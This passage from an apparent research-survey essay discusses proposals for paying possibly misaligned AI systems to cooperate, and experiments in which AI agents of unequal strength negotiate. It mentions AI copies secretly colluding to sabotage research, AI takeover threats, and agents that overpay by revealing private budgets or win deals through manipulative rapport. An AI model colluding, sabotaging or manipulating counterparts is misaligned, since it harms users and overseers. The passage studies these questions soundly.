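| 25% | just over 5% | 76% |
| 5% | just over 25% | 60% |

Without a deal, people can expect 70%. They gain from the deals in the first two rows but not the third, so the AI's distrust can prevent a deal even when people intend to honor it. Redwood adds that an implausibly generous offer may make the AI more suspicious.

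AI systems have good reason to be suspicious of people's offers. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers control much of what the systems see and believe. An offer of payment might be another test. Lukas Finnveden has therefore suggested that AI companies publish a policy stating when they intend to be honest with AI systems. According to *Being honest with AIs*, such a policy could be more credible if it appealed to people's moral intuitions, because people would then have another reason to keep their promises.

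The AI also takes a risk by negotiating. If it admits that it is misaligned, the company can use that information against it, and the AI may not remember the conversation. Redwood suggests that the company promise to compensate the AI for this admission.

Redwood also proposes a foundation to hold the AI's payment, since an AI can't currently enforce a contract in court. The foundation's trustees would have a duty to represent the AI's interests, so the AI would have to trust them more than the company. They could spend the money on any harmless purpose the AI chose, such as a charity or computing time for the AI to reflect on its values. Most of the money would stay in the foundation until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The delay gives the AI a reason to want people to stay in control, but also requires it to trust them for longer.

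A company may not be able to promise what the AI wants. One commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* points out that no company can guarantee how people will treat its models in the distant future, and that promises it can't keep might make all human promises less credible. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that nobody alive today has the authority to give away the resources of future generations. There may therefore be nobody who can offer a share of the universe to a risk-neutral AI that wants one.

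People may also have little time to make a deal. At first, developers may control a model so well that they don't need its agreement. If AI abilities improve very quickly, they could soon have nothing large enough to offer it. Slower progress would leave more time between those two points.

The taxonomy therefore favours exchanges that both sides can complete and check soon. A company might pay a retired model to point out when its copies secretly worked together to sabotage research. Researchers could check the evidence, and the AI wouldn't have to wait long to be paid. A promise not to attempt a takeover is much harder to buy, because people may not be able to check it until it is too late.

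These smaller deals also require less of the AI. According to the taxonomy, it only has to behave better when offered a deal and respond to whether people seem likely to keep it. Alexa Pan of Redwood, quoted in the Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, similarly says that an AI doesn't need inner experiences to make a deal, as long as it acts as if it can.

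## What happens when AI agents of unequal ability play and negotiate?

Bargaining with an AI system that could take what it wants is still theoretical. But in 2025 and 2026, several research groups set AI agents of unequal strength against each other. Depending on the experiment, the stronger agent had larger payoffs, a weapon with a wider reach, a better market position or a more capable underlying model.

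### Agents that learn by trial and error

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *Fairness over Equality*. In this method, an agent tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn it more points. Their agents played Coins, a game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. In the unequal version, one agent gets 1.5 points for any coin and the other gets 0.5. Taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose points, so cooperating means leaving those coins alone.

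| What happens | High-reward agent | Low-reward agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-reward agent takes its own coin | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Low-reward agent takes the other's coin | −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Low-reward agent takes its own coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High-reward agent takes the other's coin | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Agents that cared only about their own points took coins of both colours and averaged about zero points. The table predicts this if each agent takes half the coins of each colour, because each agent's gains and losses cancel out. If both had cooperated, each pair of coins would have earned one agent 1.5 points and the other 0.5.

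Researchers often encourage cooperation between learning agents by penalising inequality. Inequity aversion takes points from an agent when its recent rewards are lower or higher than the others'. Social value orientation does so when the ratio between the agent's rewards and the others' differs from a target, here equality. Both methods make sense for identical agents, since an agent that is ahead has probably been defecting. When agents are unequal, one may be ahead only because its coins are worth more.

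The payoffs from Beckenkamp and colleagues' experiment in Bonn show how such a penalty can backfire. Suppose players lose half a point for each point they are behind and a tenth of a point for each point they are ahead. If both have payoffs of 12, 8, 4 and 0, the penalty reduces the gain from defecting on a cooperator from 4 points to 2.8. But if the other player has payoffs of 18, 12, 6 and 0, the worse-paid player is already behind when both cooperate. Defecting ends the penalty for being behind, which raises the gain to 4.8.

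Something similar happened in Demir and colleagues' other game, Harvest. Ten agents pick apples, which grow back only if the agents leave enough unpicked. An agent can also zap another out of the game for 25 steps. Half the agents got 1.5 points per apple and half got 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents lost so many points for being behind that they stopped moving, and the others took the remaining apples. With social value orientation, both types zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward agents to narrow the gap.

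They made three changes to these methods:

- They compared how well each agent was doing relative to its own best and worst results. In their example, a prisoner with an earlier conviction gets five extra years whatever happens. If both prisoners stay silent, they get one year and six years, but each is two thirds of the way from their own worst outcome to their own best. The revised method therefore sees no inequality to correct.
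- They made fairness count for more with agents that had an advantage. In Coins, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives the high-reward agent a weight of 12 and the low-reward agent a weight of 4 under inequity aversion. In Harvest, the weights are 6 and 4.
- They let agents estimate how the others were doing from what they could see and what nearby agents told them, so that no agent needed access to everybody's rewards.

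With the revised inequity aversion, both agents in Coins learned to take only their own coins, and low-reward agents in Harvest no longer targeted high-reward ones. Demir and colleagues present these results as learning curves averaged over ten training runs and give no table of final scores. In another version of Harvest, some agents were stronger because their zap had a wider reach. Ordinary inequity aversion widened the gap between stronger and weaker agents, and the revised method removed it.

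The experiment doesn't show whether the strong needed a stricter standard, because Demir and colleagues tested all three changes together. Which agent in Coins is the strong one is also debatable. The high-reward agent gets more from each coin, but the low-reward agent can take 3 points from the other and lose only 1 in return, which makes it stronger in Colnaghi and colleagues' sense. According to the table, the pair's total is the same whether the high-reward agent takes the other's coin or leaves it for the other to collect, but it is 4 points lower if the low-reward agent takes the other's coin than if it leaves it. If the agent that can do more harm should meet the stricter standard, the weights in Coins should be reversed.

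### Language models in repeated games

Language models bring habits from their training to a game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly in ten-round games. Sixteen, mainly smaller models, all played each other, and nine larger ones played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat. The standard prisoner's dilemma used Axelrod's payoffs for both players, and the models knew the number of rounds.

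In April 2026, Affonso reported cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how some of the models responded to the opponent's last move in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

| Model | Cooperated after the opponent cooperated | Cooperated after the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
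| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three play something close to tit-for-tat. They would soon stop cooperating with GPT-5 Nano because it defects, and they would do the same to a much more capable defector. The experiment can't show whether they also respond to an opponent's strength, since Affonso combines the results for all opponents and the prompt called the opponent only "another player".

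The larger Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku models about 40%. This may be weak evidence about capability, because the two groups faced different mixes of opponents.

The last round is more informative because the opponent can no longer retaliate, like a player too weak to do so. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. The two models might therefore treat a partner who can never retaliate very differently, although neither was playing against a weaker model here.

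*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) compared games against a fixed partner with games against changing partners, where retaliation is also harder. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. The language models mostly didn't follow this pattern. When partners changed, Qwen still always cooperated, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

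Models also respond to differences that shouldn't matter in theory. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves the patience thresholds unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (January 2026) found that it substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, often in opposite directions. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. A model might therefore treat a partner differently when the stakes are unequal, without a good strategic reason.

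None of these three experiments gave the two players different payoffs or told a model how capable its opponent was, so they don't show whether language models reciprocate the same way with strong and weak players.

### When one side has the better model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested unequal models more directly in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where nine models negotiated the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget, and the two sides could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

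Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weaker model loses by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing below.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from the retail price | Average payment compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | same |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
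| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

The 9.5% average drop in earnings that Zhu and colleagues report for weak sellers is a drop in the price they received. Their profit must have fallen by a larger percentage, because their costs stayed the same. If an item costs the seller $80 and would normally sell for $100, a price 9.5% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50. The average payment was more than $1.2 million in every pairing, so the most expensive items largely determine the last column.

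In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, says stronger agents can "exploit weaker ones to get a better deal". Most of the results in the table show only that the stronger agents bargained better. The weaker agent could have refused, and a seller who accepts a lower price may still make a profit.

Some deals left a user worse off than no deal would have. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for the stronger DeepSeek-R1. These were mainly failures to follow instructions.

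The clearest exploitation involved buyers with more money than they needed. Some sellers asked for the buyer's budget early, then used that information to demand more than the retail price. Several models acting as buyers revealed their budget and paid the higher price, although their instructions said to keep the budget private unless necessary. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 didn't overpay in this way.

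### Whether the users notice

Unlike Zhu and colleagues' agents, those in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) acted for real users who could notice a bad deal. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents ran the same market four times. In two markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees didn't know which model they had.

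In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. The gap was sometimes much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

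The users didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. These averages could hide unfair deals if some favoured one side and some the other, but the users' rankings also showed little difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If people had no real preference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

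Anthropic found that Opus bargained well and saw no sign that it behaved badly. No employee lost money by having Haiku as an agent, because the only deals carried out with real goods came from a market where every agent was Opus. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues. In a commercial market, the stronger agent might have more reason to mislead the weaker one.

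Giving agents better instructions did little to protect users here. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, after allowing for higher asking prices, on what they sold for. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) similarly found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. In that study, employees in six offices had Claude agents trade books on their behalf, and Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

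The user's presence may help more. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (October 2026) tested agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. In an ultimatum game and a bicycle sale, a simulated user's presence increased their own agent's earnings. Two people with equally capable agents might therefore get unequal results if only one person is present.

### Tough bargaining and the chance to leave

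A strong negotiator can succeed without being accommodating. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (April 2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 price negotiations between five frontier models, where each side had a secret limit on what it would pay or accept. The most successful model opened with an aggressive price and conceded gradually. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures. Strength here means bargaining skill, and the experiment shows that a model can lose by being too generous, even when nobody cheats it.

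But a ruthless agent can do badly if others are free to leave. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (June 2026), researchers led by Michelle Vaccaro at MIT ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that people had designed. One agent had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, without regard for fairness. Others often walked away, so it struggled to gain much. Warm agents did better on average. One of them, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. Its success shows that a friendly agent may still be bargaining hard, which could make a bad deal harder for a user to notice.

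Walking away is a weaker threat when there is nobody else to deal with. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (February 2026), every buyer model tested did worse when the seller had a monopoly. The seller's advantage came from its market position, so it could get a better price without being the more capable model.
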